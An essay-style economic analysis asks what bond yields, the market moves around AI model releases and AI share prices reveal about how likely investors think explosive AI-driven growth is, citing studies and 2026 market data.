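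Growth over the 30 years averages about 5.7% across the two possibilities, and putting that average into the simple rule would give a yield of 6.7%. This overstates the rise in the yield fivefold, because it counts growth in the boom as fully as growth in the ordinary world.

A more extreme boom makes almost no difference. At worst, the payment is worth nothing in the boom, and the bond loses a fraction p of its price, where p is the probability of the boom. This puts a ceiling on the rise in a 30-year yield:

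rise ≤ −ln(1 − p) / 30

For a probability of 20%, the ceiling is 0.74 points, and growth of 30% already comes within a hundredth of a point of it. Extinction reaches the ceiling exactly. These are the yields for other probabilities and for a milder boom:

| Chance of a boom | Yield if the boom brings 10% growth | Yield if it brings 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
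| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Interest rates reach the huge levels of the certain case only when investors are nearly sure of explosive growth. At low probabilities, the value of θ matters little. With θ at 0.53, the value from the cross-country data, a 20% chance of 30% growth still raises the yield by 0.7 percentage points.

The effect depends on a bond's maturity. A ten-year bond matures before the boom can start, so its yield stays at 3%. The 16-year yield rises by 1.1 points, more than the 30-year yield, because the 16-year bond loses nearly as much of its price and the loss is spread over fewer years. Real investors wouldn't know when the boom would start, so yields would vary more smoothly across maturities. But the differences between maturities could still be more informative than a single yield, since many other influences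 tend to move all long-term yields together.

### How much can a yield reveal about the probability?

Turning the formula around gives the probability that would explain a rise in the 30-year yield:

p ≈ 1 − e^(−30 × rise)

A rise of 0.1 percentage points corresponds to a probability of about 3%, and a rise of one point to 26%. Misjudging the other influences on yields by one point therefore makes the probability estimate wrong by about 26 percentage points.

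Errors of that size are normal. During 2022, the American 30-year real yield rose by two points. If AI had been the only cause, investors would have gone from ignoring the possibility of a boom to giving it a 45% chance. The essay by Chow and colleagues much more plausibly attributes the rise to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Their model also predicts a 30-year rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, but the actual rate was 1.6%. That gap is larger than the effect of a 20% chance of a boom.

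The level of yields therefore can't show whether investors see a 5% or a 20% chance of explosive growth, though it can be evidence against near-certainty. The essay goes further, claiming that markets are "decisively rejecting" very short timelines. It calculates that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 should have raised 30-year rates by 13 percentage points, and a 20% chance by 2043 should have raised them by 1.1.

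These figures are larger than the ones above partly because Chow and colleagues assume that the yearly chance stays the same after the stated date, so a 50% chance within five years becomes a 98% chance within thirty. Someone who thinks AI will either take off by 2027 or run into obstacles that last for decades could also give a 50% chance by 2027. For that person, the chance over the bond's whole life is still 50%, and the yield should rise by only 2.3 points.

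A rise of 2.3 points would still have been hard to reconcile with the low real rates of 2022, so the essay is probably right that few investors then saw a 50% chance of a takeoff within five years. Those rates were much weaker evidence that investors didn't see a 10% or 20% chance.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Studying how yields change when news about AI arrives doesn't require knowing what they would be without AI. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) did this for US government bonds in *Pricing Transformative AI*, using major model releases in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. This period starts after the release of ChatGPT and ends before the US tariff announcements of 2025.

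For each of the fifteen model release dates with enough data on both sides, Andrews and Farboodi compared yields 15 trading days before with yields 15 trading days after. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The fall began about seven trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models.

To see whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same two years. For bonds of ten years or longer, only 2% to 3% of random sets gave an average change as extreme. With a window of five days on each side, the result was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

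Yields moved by ordinary amounts around the releases, but mostly downward. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large moves in both directions, assuming that some releases would be better than investors expected and others worse.

Under a simple version of the theory, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth, think an extreme outcome is less likely, or both. Extreme outcomes include extinction and unlimited abundance, which affect bonds in the same way because money is useless after either. If only investors' views of these outcomes changed, each release lowered their estimate of the yearly probability by about 0.13 percentage points.

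That explanation is hard to believe for all fifteen releases together. Fifteen falls of 0.12 points add up to 1.8 points. By the formula above, a fall that large would require investors to have started with at least a 42% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years, even if that chance then fell to zero. The probability could have risen again between releases, but then the releases would be a poor guide to how investors' views of AI changed overall.

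The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It drops DeepSeek and divides the releases by how the median forecast moved on the Metaculus question of when the first general AI system will arrive. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that appeared to be good news about AI progress.

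The result remains statistically significant when any one release date is removed, including the date GPT-4 and the first Claude model were both released, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing two or three chosen dates can make it insignificant. With all 30 releases included and a window of 30 trading days on each side of each release, the result is insignificant once Andrews and Farboodi correct for having tested many types of bond.

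The growing number of releases creates another problem. Sixteen release dates fell in 2025, and every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of one of them. That leaves no period in 2025 without a nearby release to use for comparison, so the method has to separate the effects of neighbouring releases by assuming that yields respond to each in the same way. The falls in yields are probably more than chance, but it is much less clear that AI news caused them.

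### Why would better AI lower yields?

The simplest version of the theory predicts that interest rates will rise if investors expect better AI to speed up growth. If AI did cause the falls, investors might instead have expected it to slow growth by replacing workers without raising output much. They might also have become less worried about extinction as they saw more capable models, though this seems unlikely.

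Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a change in the probability of extinction or abundance could be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make both inflation-linked and ordinary bonds worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price. But at long maturities, ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones. Beliefs about these outcomes therefore can't be the only cause, although the change in relative prices was only marginally significant.

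Other explanations allow investors to expect faster growth while yields fall. They differ on who gains from AI and what those people do with the money:

- **The gains go to shareholders.** Households that mainly hold safe bonds may expect lower wages and want to save more.
- **The rich save more of their income.** If AI makes wealthy people wealthier, a larger share of all income goes into savings, and some of it into safe bonds.
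- **Government debt becomes safer.** Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors would accept a lower yield on government bonds.

Howard Kung and James Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, treat the falling yields as a puzzle, not necessarily as a sign of pessimism about AI. Andrews and Farboodi credit Kung and his colleagues with the explanation based on government debt. Similarly, PIMCO, a large bond manager, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower real rates for some years by increasing precautionary saving and improving expectations for public finances, even if it raises growth later.

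The evidence that government debt became safer is weak. If government debt alone had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened in 2023 and 2024, but it hardly changed. In the larger sample, the cost of insurance against a US default also moved mostly as it did around random dates.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives some indirect support to explanations based on who gains from AI. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Investors might expect open models to spread the gains more widely. But this comparison splits an already small number of releases into two smaller groups.

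Chow and colleagues thought inequality would only dampen the rise in rates. They reasoned that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit people throughout the economy. This reasoning is persuasive when applied to a full boom, but less so for the years before one, when AI might raise profits and threaten wages without making most people richer.

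### Saving to secure a share of AI labour

People might also save more because their wealth could determine how much of the AI economy they own. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this motive by assuming that transformative AI replaces all human workers and that their wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this income depends on how much capital it owns compared with everyone else when the AI arrives.

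Maresca uses two sets of arrival dates, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus. In both, growth jumps to 30% a year after AI arrives. He compares a world in which every household gets the same share with one in which shares are proportional to wealth. These are the real interest rates in the first year:

| Forecast and how AI income is shared | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
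| Cotra, equal shares | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra, in proportion to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus, equal shares | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus, in proportion to wealth | 16.3% | 12.5% |

With equal shares, the chance that AI arrives within a year is too small to affect the one-year rate much. With proportional shares, even that small chance matters because a household that falls behind just before AI arrives loses income permanently. Households therefore save about 80% of output at first. Because they all do this, no household increases its share, but any that stopped would lose part of its own. Maresca admits that these savings rates are extreme.

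In the model, interest rates rise even though households save more, which normally lowers rates. A household's share of AI income depends only on how much capital it owns, such as machines and company assets, not on its bonds. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up a chance at a larger share, so borrowers have to pay higher interest. The return from using capital falls because there is so much of it.

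Whether interest rates rise or fall therefore depends on what counts as wealth. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would have to pay only the same return as capital, which falls as people save more. Maresca's households would then push interest rates down by saving to secure a share of AI income. Governments and companies haven't decided how to divide such income, so the theory can't show which case is more realistic.

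### Would anyone correct a mistaken interest rate?

All these arguments assume that bond yields reflect somebody's considered view of AI, but most bond traders may never think about explosive growth. They focus on central banks, inflation and government borrowing, and few have to defend a view about the economy thirty years from now. Chow and colleagues reply that a few well-informed traders are enough, because they can profit from everyone else's errors until their trades correct prices.

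Their essay gives two examples. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before officials released any definitive information. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, even though lithium's role was secret. The economist Armen Alchian worked out from the share prices that the bombs used lithium.

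In both cases, investors were judging something that had already happened, and some of them probably knew people with the relevant facts. Forecasting growth decades ahead is much harder, and traders have no long record of similar forecasts to learn from. Chow and colleagues list tests of how well markets forecast over long periods as future work.

The yields around model releases are some evidence that bond investors pay attention to them. But Andrews and Farboodi report that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved around releases as they did around random dates. Nvidia is the main supplier of AI chips, so its shares would probably react if investors were revising their view of the whole economy after each release, though opposite effects on profits and interest rates could cancel out.

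Traders who foresee a boom may also gain little from being early. The obvious bet is to sell borrowed government bonds and buy them back after yields rise and prices fall. Chow and colleagues calculate that a three-point rise in yields would cut the price of a fund of long-term bonds by about 60%. If the right probability of a boom is instead 20%, yields should rise by only about 0.7 points, and the gain would be closer to 15%. The trader would lose more than that if yields fell by one point for an unrelated reason.

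The trade also depends on other investors changing their minds before the boom. Afterwards, the trader would be rich anyway and hardly need the profit, and if AI causes extinction, the profit is useless. Chow and colleagues answer that other investors would have time to react unless AI took off almost overnight. They also suggest borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now, which makes sense even if yields never rise. That works for governments and large foundations, but few households can borrow for thirty years at anything near the government's rate.

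Even a trader who is right about AI has limited capital. Suppose someone with $1 million short-sells $5 million of long-term bonds whose price moves by about 20% for each percentage-point change in yield. If yields first fall by one point, the trader loses the whole $1 million before the boom arrives. In early 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government debt, so a small group of AI specialists could not have moved its price much with their own money.

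These limits matter less if many people come to expect explosive growth. Even without speculators, interest rates would rise if ordinary savers, pension funds and companies expected to be much richer and saved less. So low yields are better evidence that most savers don't expect a boom than that the best-informed people think one is unlikely.

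## Did AI expectations drive the rise in bond yields in 2026?

In 2022, low real interest rates were good evidence that few investors expected explosive growth soon. By late 2026, real rates were no longer low. In October, US government bond yields reached their highest level in more than two decades, and many investors attributed part of the rise to AI. Some cited heavy borrowing by AI companies, and others cited the prospect of AI making the whole economy grow faster. Only expectations of faster growth would be useful evidence about whether investors expect AI progress to accelerate.

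### How far did yields rise?

Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* puts the nominal 30-year yield at 4.61% on the day before the war with Iran began. The ten-year yield was below 4% at its low for the year. By June it had risen more than half a point, to 4.45%, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Says Treasury Yields Driven by Fed Bets, Not AI, for Now* (2026). Financial Express reports the October peaks. A month later the ten-year yield was 4.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026). Carew's *US yields close to flat as investors await November jobs report* gives the December figures.

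| Date in 2026 | Ten-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war with Iran | Low for the year below 4% | 4.61% |
| Early October, peak | 5.34% | 5.69% |
| 3 November | 4.95% | 5.32% |
| 3 December | 5.08% | 5.42% |

Most of the rise in nominal yields in 2026 came from higher real yields, not from investors expecting more inflation. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, put the 30-year real yield at about 3% in mid-August, near an 18-year high. British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade, while inflation expectations had stayed broadly steady.

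By 3 December the 30-year real yield was 3.31%, about twice its level at the end of 2022, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.93%, and Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure* gives its average since 2023 as 1.9%. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields, a common measure of expected inflation, was only 2.13 percentage points.

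### Could an energy shock raise real yields?

The war raised oil prices and led to the biggest surge in US inflation since 2023. But Jonathan Hill of Barclays argued in May that if investors had expected high inflation to last, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields should have widened (Bloomberg, *Strategists warn yields to stay high even if West Asia conflict ends*, 2026).

Inflation can also raise real yields indirectly, because the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate to fight inflation. Before the war, traders expected the Fed to cut rates. By June they put the chance of an increase by December above 60%. The Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September, to between 3.75% and 4%. More's *US Treasury yields rise as 10-year tops 5% on higher oil prices* reports that in early December traders put the chance of another increase that month above 90%. PIMCO's *AI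 Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* concludes that changing expectations of Fed policy explain the rise in yields since late February far better than AI does.

That explanation was reasonable in June, but it explains the later rise in 30-year yields less well. If investors expect the Fed's rate to be one point higher for three years and then return to its old level, the average rate they expect rises by 0.3 points over the next ten years, but by only 0.1 points over 30 years. The 30-year yield rose by nearly 1.1 points from the eve of the war to the October peak. To account for all of that rise, investors would have to expect the Fed's rate to stay more than three points higher for ten years. In mid-October, traders expected one more increase in 2026 and another in 2027, so investors must also have changed their minds about something more lasting.

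One possible explanation unrelated to AI is a higher term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, declines to say where he expects interest rates to go. Newsquawk's *Fed Chair Warsh summary* suggests that this may have raised the term premium. After the Fed's July meeting, the 30-year yield rose above 5.20% while short-term yields fell.

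### Deficits and AI companies' debts

The US government is also borrowing heavily, but the size of its deficit can't explain why yields jumped in 2026. The deficit is around 6% of GDP, about the same as in fiscal 2024 (6.3%) and 2025 (5.9%). If borrowing caused the jump, investors must have become less willing to finance it.

In Business Times' *US Fed's Waller says safety premium for Treasuries is gone* (2026), Fed governor Christopher Waller says investors no longer accept a lower yield on US government debt in exchange for safety and ease of sale. His claim weakens one explanation for the falls in yields around model releases, which depends on AI having made this debt seem safer. The research he cites shows this safety premium shrinking over several years, so its loss too can explain a higher level of yields better than a jump within months.

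AI companies' borrowing changed much faster. The New York Times' *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together issued less than $30 billion of debt a year on average from 2020 to 2024. They issued more than $100 billion in 2025 and had passed $200 billion by August 2026. Many of these bonds have long maturities and high credit ratings, so they compete with government bonds for money from pension funds and insurers. Merrill, an investment firm, calls this crowding out but considers it only one of several causes of the rise in yields.

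The total supply of bonds looks less unusual. BNP Paribas Asset Management calculated that if US debt issuance continued at its summer pace, the total for 2026 would be similar to the totals for 2020 and 2021. Yields were far lower in those years, though the Fed was also buying large amounts of bonds. PIMCO found in June that AI borrowing had mainly affected the long-term bonds of the largest AI spenders, whose yields had risen relative to those of government bonds.

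By contrast, PIMCO's president, Christian Stracke, later attributed the rise in yields to AI companies' demand for capital rather than to inflation, according to Financial Express. The two views partly concern different periods, since the ten-year yield rose another 0.9 percentage points between June and the October peak.

Debt issuance also understates how much capital AI companies use. For years they paid for data centres mostly from their own profits, money they could otherwise have lent or returned to shareholders. Spending from profits can raise interest rates even if a company issues no bonds.

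### ING's estimate of AI's share

Strategists at the bank ING consider inflation and government deficits the main causes of the recent rise in bond yields and attribute about a fifth of it to AI, according to Financial Express. They estimate that roughly 70% of AI's effect comes from expectations of higher productivity and growth, and about 25% from AI companies issuing more debt. Expected growth would then explain about 14% of the total rise, and AI companies' debt about 5%.

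By ING's estimates, AI contributed about 0.22 points of the 1.1-point rise in the 30-year yield up to October, including 0.15 from growth expectations and 0.05 from borrowing. Financial Express explains ING's reasoning but gives no method or margin of error for these estimates, so they are better treated as informed judgement than measurement.

ING's reasoning also makes the 70% hard to interpret. ING argues that if AI makes businesses more productive, investors will expect companies to borrow and invest more, which raises expected interest rates. In the interest-rate rule described earlier, rates rise because people expect to be richer and so save less. ING's argument concerns future demand for capital, so even its growth category doesn't show that investors expect households to become much richer.

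Jacob Manoukian, head of US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, told Reuters that the bond market might be anticipating "a little bit of a better productivity cycle" (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). He presented this as a neglected possibility rather than the main cause of rising yields, and he was not describing explosive growth. He also expected AI companies' debt issuance to reach perhaps half of the US government's issuance of interest-paying bonds by the end of the year.

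### What Federal Reserve officials have said

Fed officials have to estimate the neutral interest rate, the real rate at which the economy runs at full capacity once temporary shocks have passed. In a July speech, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson described how AI might change it. Permanently faster productivity growth would make companies want to invest more and could make households save less because they expect higher incomes. Both would raise the neutral rate.

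In the same speech, *Navigating Economic Shocks*, Jefferson (2026) cautioned that the historical relationship between productivity growth and real interest rates is noisy, and that AI could lower the neutral rate by increasing inequality, since the rich save more. He didn't claim that AI had caused the rise in yields.

Later that month, Warsh (2026) said in *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* that nominal and real yields were "materially higher" than at the Fed's previous meeting six weeks earlier, with some of the largest changes between meetings in two decades. In testimony to Congress, he described the AI investment boom as a major source of pressure on prices. In his Jackson Hole speech, he recalled that economists used to expect a lasting excess of capital because attractive investments were too few. An AI investment boom could end that excess and raise real rates for as long as companies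 keep building, even if the data centres later prove disappointing.

Waller has linked yields to growth most directly. In September he named concerns about government finances and competition for capital from AI infrastructure as reasons for higher yields. On 13 October, according to 李 in *美联储理事沃勒：收益率上升帮助美联储抑制需求*, he said higher real yields reflect the growth investors expect. He also said AI investment could raise inflation in the short term, while its productivity benefits would take years to show up in the inflation data.

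Other Fed officials don't treat even a modest productivity boom as established. The St. Louis Fed speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* is optimistic about AI but finds the productivity data inconclusive so far. It considers the AI boom's effect on demand real, citing demand for data centres, electricity and memory chips, and consumers who spend more because their shares have risen.

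### The October sell-off as a test

In mid-October, investors began to doubt that AI investment would pay off. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar, and Anthropic's revenue growth showed signs of slowing. The research firm Gartner estimated that AI data centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, but projected revenue of only $3.6 trillion.

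Business Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wakeup call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% in the same week that the ten-year yield fell about 0.17 percentage points. The two had not both fallen that much in the same week since the tariff turmoil of April 2025.

Inflation is a poor explanation for the fall in yields that week. Yardeni (2026) notes in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that two inflation reports were higher than expected, which would normally raise yields. Deficits don't explain the fall either. A collapse in AI investment would probably reduce tax revenue and increase government borrowing, so yields should have risen if investors were mainly worried about public debt. The week is good evidence that beliefs about AI can affect yields, though it doesn't show how much of the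 earlier rise they caused.

Yardeni thinks investors lowered their expectations of growth. John Briggs of Natixis instead emphasises borrowing. Investors who lose money on AI bonds would be less willing to buy new ones, so fewer would compete with government debt. We can't tell from the sell-off which explanation is right, because bad news about returns on AI lowers both expected growth and the amount companies can invest. An invention that let companies run the same AI on far fewer chips could help separate the two explanations, because it could improve the outlook for growth while reducing the need for capital.

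Two other forces also lowered yields that week, and both could do so without any change in forecasts of economic growth. Some investors sold shares and bought government bonds for safety, as they often do when shares fall. Many trend-following funds had also bet heavily on falling bond prices, and they had to buy bonds to close those bets.

CoreWeave's bonds fell in price, so their yields rose while the government's fell. If AI companies had only wanted to borrow less, yields on their bonds should have fallen too. Lenders had become more worried about being repaid, which is slight evidence for a flight to safety and lower expected returns rather than a simple drop in the demand for loans.

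### What chance of an explosion fits the rise?

The table uses the previous section's formula to show what probability of explosive growth or extinction would account for the rise in the 30-year yield from the eve of the war to the October peak, and for the shares in ING's estimate. The calculation treats the whole nominal rise as real because inflation expectations changed little. For comparison, the table shows how much faster the economy would have to grow every year to produce the same rise. The lower figure uses a θ of 1, and the higher one uses the cross-country estimate of 0.53.

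| Part of the rise | Size in points | Extra annual growth that would explain it | Chance of an explosion that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.08 | 1.1–2.0 points | 28% |
| ING's share for AI | 0.22 | 0.2–0.4 points | 6% |
| ING's share for expected growth | 0.15 | 0.15–0.3 points | 4% |

If ING is right, the growth-related part of the rise supports at most about a 4% chance of an explosion, on top of the chance investors already saw before the war. Even that assumes they expect no ordinary productivity gains from AI. An extra 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points of growth a year would explain the same rise without any chance of an explosion, and this explanation seems much more likely. That much extra growth would be useful for a rich country, but it is tiny compared with growth of 30% a year.

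Fed officials have ordinary productivity gains in mind too. A speech from the Philadelphia Fed (2026) describes a scenario in which long-run productivity grows noticeably faster than 2.25% a year. The speaker thinks it will probably take years to tell which scenario is under way.

Investors could believe that the chance of an explosion is higher than 4%. AI may also be lowering yields, for instance by making worried workers save more, which would hide part of the effect of a higher chance. And an explosion expected only near the end of the 30 years would raise the yield less than one expected sooner. The calculation shows only that a small chance of an explosion would be enough to explain the rise in yields.

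Chow and colleagues' model provides only weak evidence that investors have changed their minds about an explosion. In December 2026 the 30-year real rate was half a percentage point above the level the model predicts if there is no chance of transformative AI. Taken literally, that gap corresponds to a 14% chance of an explosion. But in 2022 the rate was below the model's prediction by more than twice as much.

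Yields at different maturities also point mostly to causes other than AI expectations. On 3 December real yields were 2.81% on two-year bonds, 2.93% on ten-year and 3.31% on 30-year. A growth explosion more than ten years away would raise only the 30-year yield. The gap of 0.38 percentage points between the ten-year and 30-year yields would correspond to an 11% probability of such an explosion if nothing else contributed, but some of the gap is probably an ordinary term premium. The two-year yield is also high, which expected Fed rate increases and heavy investment today can explain more easily than expectations about distant growth.

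METR's November assessment of Anthropic moved some forecasts by years. If it had also made bond investors raise their probability of an explosion by 20 percentage points, the 30-year yield should have risen by about 0.7 points. Between 3 November and 3 December, the yield rose by 0.1 points, which corresponds to about 3 percentage points of probability. News of higher oil prices and strong manufacturing also pushed yields up at the start of December. Other news could have hidden a larger change in beliefs, but to hide a change of 20 percentage points, it would have had to lower the yield by about 0.6 points, well over one and a half times the fall from the October peak to early November.

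## What can share prices reveal about expected acceleration?

Bond yields depend on the whole economy, so a small chance of explosive growth barely moves them. AI companies' share prices should be more sensitive to that chance. But a share's price depends on how much profit the company will make, how long the profit will last and how heavily investors discount it. Faster AI progress can raise the price through one of these factors and lower it through another.

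### How faster progress can lower a share price

The simplest formula for the price of a share is:

price = yearly dividend / (discount rate − growth rate of dividends)

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share that pays $1 a year, with a discount rate of 10%. If investors are sure that dividends will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If they instead see an even chance of 1% or 9% growth, the share is worth $11.11 in the first case and $100 in the second, so its price is the average, $55.56. Expected growth is still 5%, but the price has almost tripled. If the chance of fast growth then falls from 50% to 40%, the price drops by 16%. A high price can therefore mean that investors are very unsure about growth, and a small change in their expectations can move it a lot.

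Faster growth also raises the discount rate. Under the interest-rate rule described earlier, if profits grow as fast as consumption, a share in the profits of the whole economy would cost 1 / (ρ + (θ − 1)g) times its dividend. When θ is 1, growth has no effect on the price. When θ is 2 and ρ is 1%, the share costs 33 times its dividend at 2% growth, but only about 3 times at 30%. If investors became certain that growth was about to jump from 2% to 30%, the share's price would fall by about 90%, even though its dividends would then grow much faster.

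A single company can do better than this if it captures a growing share of all profits, but faster progress can also make its products obsolete sooner. Suppose a company earns a profit of $10 billion a year for the four years it takes rivals to catch up. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the company might earn $15 billion a year but keep its lead for only two years, reducing its total profit from $40 billion to $30 billion.

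The gains may also go to people who own no listed shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the AI boom up to October 2026. Competition can lower prices, which moves the gains to customers, and governments can tax the profits or take control of the technology.

### Uncertainty that looks like a bubble

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents the best-known theory of share prices during technological change. In its model economy, a few small companies try out a new technology. Nobody knows how much it will raise productivity, so everyone else watches the results before deciding whether to adopt it.

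At first, the companies using the technology are too small to affect most people's wealth. Investors can spread the risk across many shares, so they don't demand a higher return. The uncertainty raises prices, as in the dividend example, because the gains from very fast growth are larger than the losses from slow growth. Good results then raise expected profits and push prices up further.

But good results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth would depend on how productive it turns out to be, and investors could no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money. They would therefore demand a higher return, which lowers share prices. Late in the process, this effect outweighs the good news about profits, and prices fall even as the technology succeeds.

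The size of the effect follows from the formulas for the two cases. Uncertainty multiplies the price by:

e^(½A²s²) if the technology stays small

e^(½(1 − 2γ)A²s²) if the whole economy adopts it

Here s is the remaining uncertainty about the productivity gain, A measures how much a lasting gain adds to the company's final value, and γ is investors' aversion to risk. In the paper's main example, γ is 4, and at the time of the adoption decision A is about 18 and s is about 3.5%. Uncertainty then raises the share price by about 22% if the technology stays small, but lowers it by about 75% if the economy adopts it. Shares in a technology that is narrowly adopted are therefore worth about 80% less than if it had narrowly missed adoption.

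This pattern looks like a bubble only in hindsight. In the example, investors give the technology about a 2% chance of adoption when it appears, and they never expect prices to fall. Historians later study the few technologies that everyone adopted, whose share prices rose on good news and then fell as the risk spread. Pástor and Veronesi argue that internet shares up to 2002 and American railway shares before the Civil War followed this pattern.

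Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, object that prices fall in the main version of the model because of an unrealistic assumption that people decide whether to adopt the technology only once, on a date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. If people can adopt the technology at any time, good news brings the expected date forward gradually. The discount rate then rises in small steps, profit growth more than offsets its effect on prices, and in the original example share prices keep rising until adoption.

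The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready show that the profitability of internet companies collapsed along with their share prices. In the AI boom, prices and profitability rose together until at least December 2025, even though many companies were already adopting AI.

The objection seems right about bubbles, but the discount rate still rises. Even if the adoption date is flexible, investors pay less for each dollar of expected profit as adoption approaches. A forecaster who ignores this when reading AI share prices will therefore underestimate how much progress investors expect.

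### Buying AI shares as insurance

People might also pay high prices for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models households that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less. The owners of private AI companies take the rest.

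Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the jump and 32% after it. Since total dividends also rise by 50%, those of AI companies rise 3.2-fold. They pay out most when households are poorest, and with the model's strong aversion to risk, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much as before. Households accept a high price for that protection:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in yearly dividends | Price of other shares |
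|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one-in-five risk that it causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction lowers both prices because no insurance can pay out afterwards.

Almost all of the premium in the third row comes from the fall in households' share of consumption. If that share stayed the same, the same equations would put AI shares at 9.1 times dividends and other shares at 8.8, even though the singularity would be just as likely and AI companies' dividends would rise just as much. AI shares could therefore double in price relative to other shares because investors changed their minds about who will gain from AI, even if they still expected it to improve at the same rate.

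AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly all of the paper's text, proofs and code. Chen supplied an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of five drafts and corrected some errors by hand. In a preface he wrote himself, he warns that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is incorrect as written. That mistake doesn't affect the prices in the table, and solving the model again from its stated assumptions gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

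The assumptions are a bigger weakness. Nobody knows whether listed companies would gain so much from a singularity, or whether governments would let shareholders keep the money. The model also gets the general level of prices badly wrong, since the S&P 500 trades at more than 70 times its dividends. It shows how insurance could raise the price of AI shares, but we can't use it to infer the probability investors assign to a singularity.

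### Paying for an event that hasn't happened

From 1954 to 1976, Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. In the early 1970s, peso deposits still paid more interest than dollar deposits, which compensated investors for the risk that the peso would fall. The extra interest looked like an easy profit year after year until 1976, when Mexico let the peso fall and it lost more than a third of its value. Economists now use the term "peso problem" for cases where prices reflect a rare event that is absent from the data.

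An AI take-off would be such an event. Suppose investors want an average return of 8% a year on an AI share and see a 2% chance each year of a take-off that quadruples its price. To average 8%, the share needs to return only about 2% in a year without a take-off. There is a 67% chance that twenty years pass without one. Someone who studied those years would find a return of about 2% and conclude that investors had overpaid, even if the investors had judged the odds correctly.

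Pástor and Veronesi describe the opposite error, in which historians look only at cases where the rare event occurred. Both errors make past returns a poor guide to whether AI shares are too expensive. But a believer can use the peso problem to justify almost any price, by always saying that the event has yet to come. Options that pay out only if a share price multiplies would be better evidence, though exchanges rarely list any that run for more than about three years.

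### DeepSeek and the price of chips

As with bond yields, looking at price changes around AI news avoids some of these difficulties. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million.

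The chip designer Broadcom also fell 17%, and the power companies Constellation and Vistra fell more than 20%. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 3%. But Apple rose 3% and the software company Salesforce 4%, which makes sense if investors expected AI to become cheaper for companies that use it.

In the growth models described earlier, AI research speeds itself up by producing better software. DeepSeek reported better software, yet the shares most closely tied to AI fell. Investors may only have expected AI to need fewer chips, but anyone using Nvidia's price to gauge expected progress would have concluded that they had become more pessimistic about AI. Some investors may also have worried about Chinese competition, which would reduce American companies' profits at any pace of progress.

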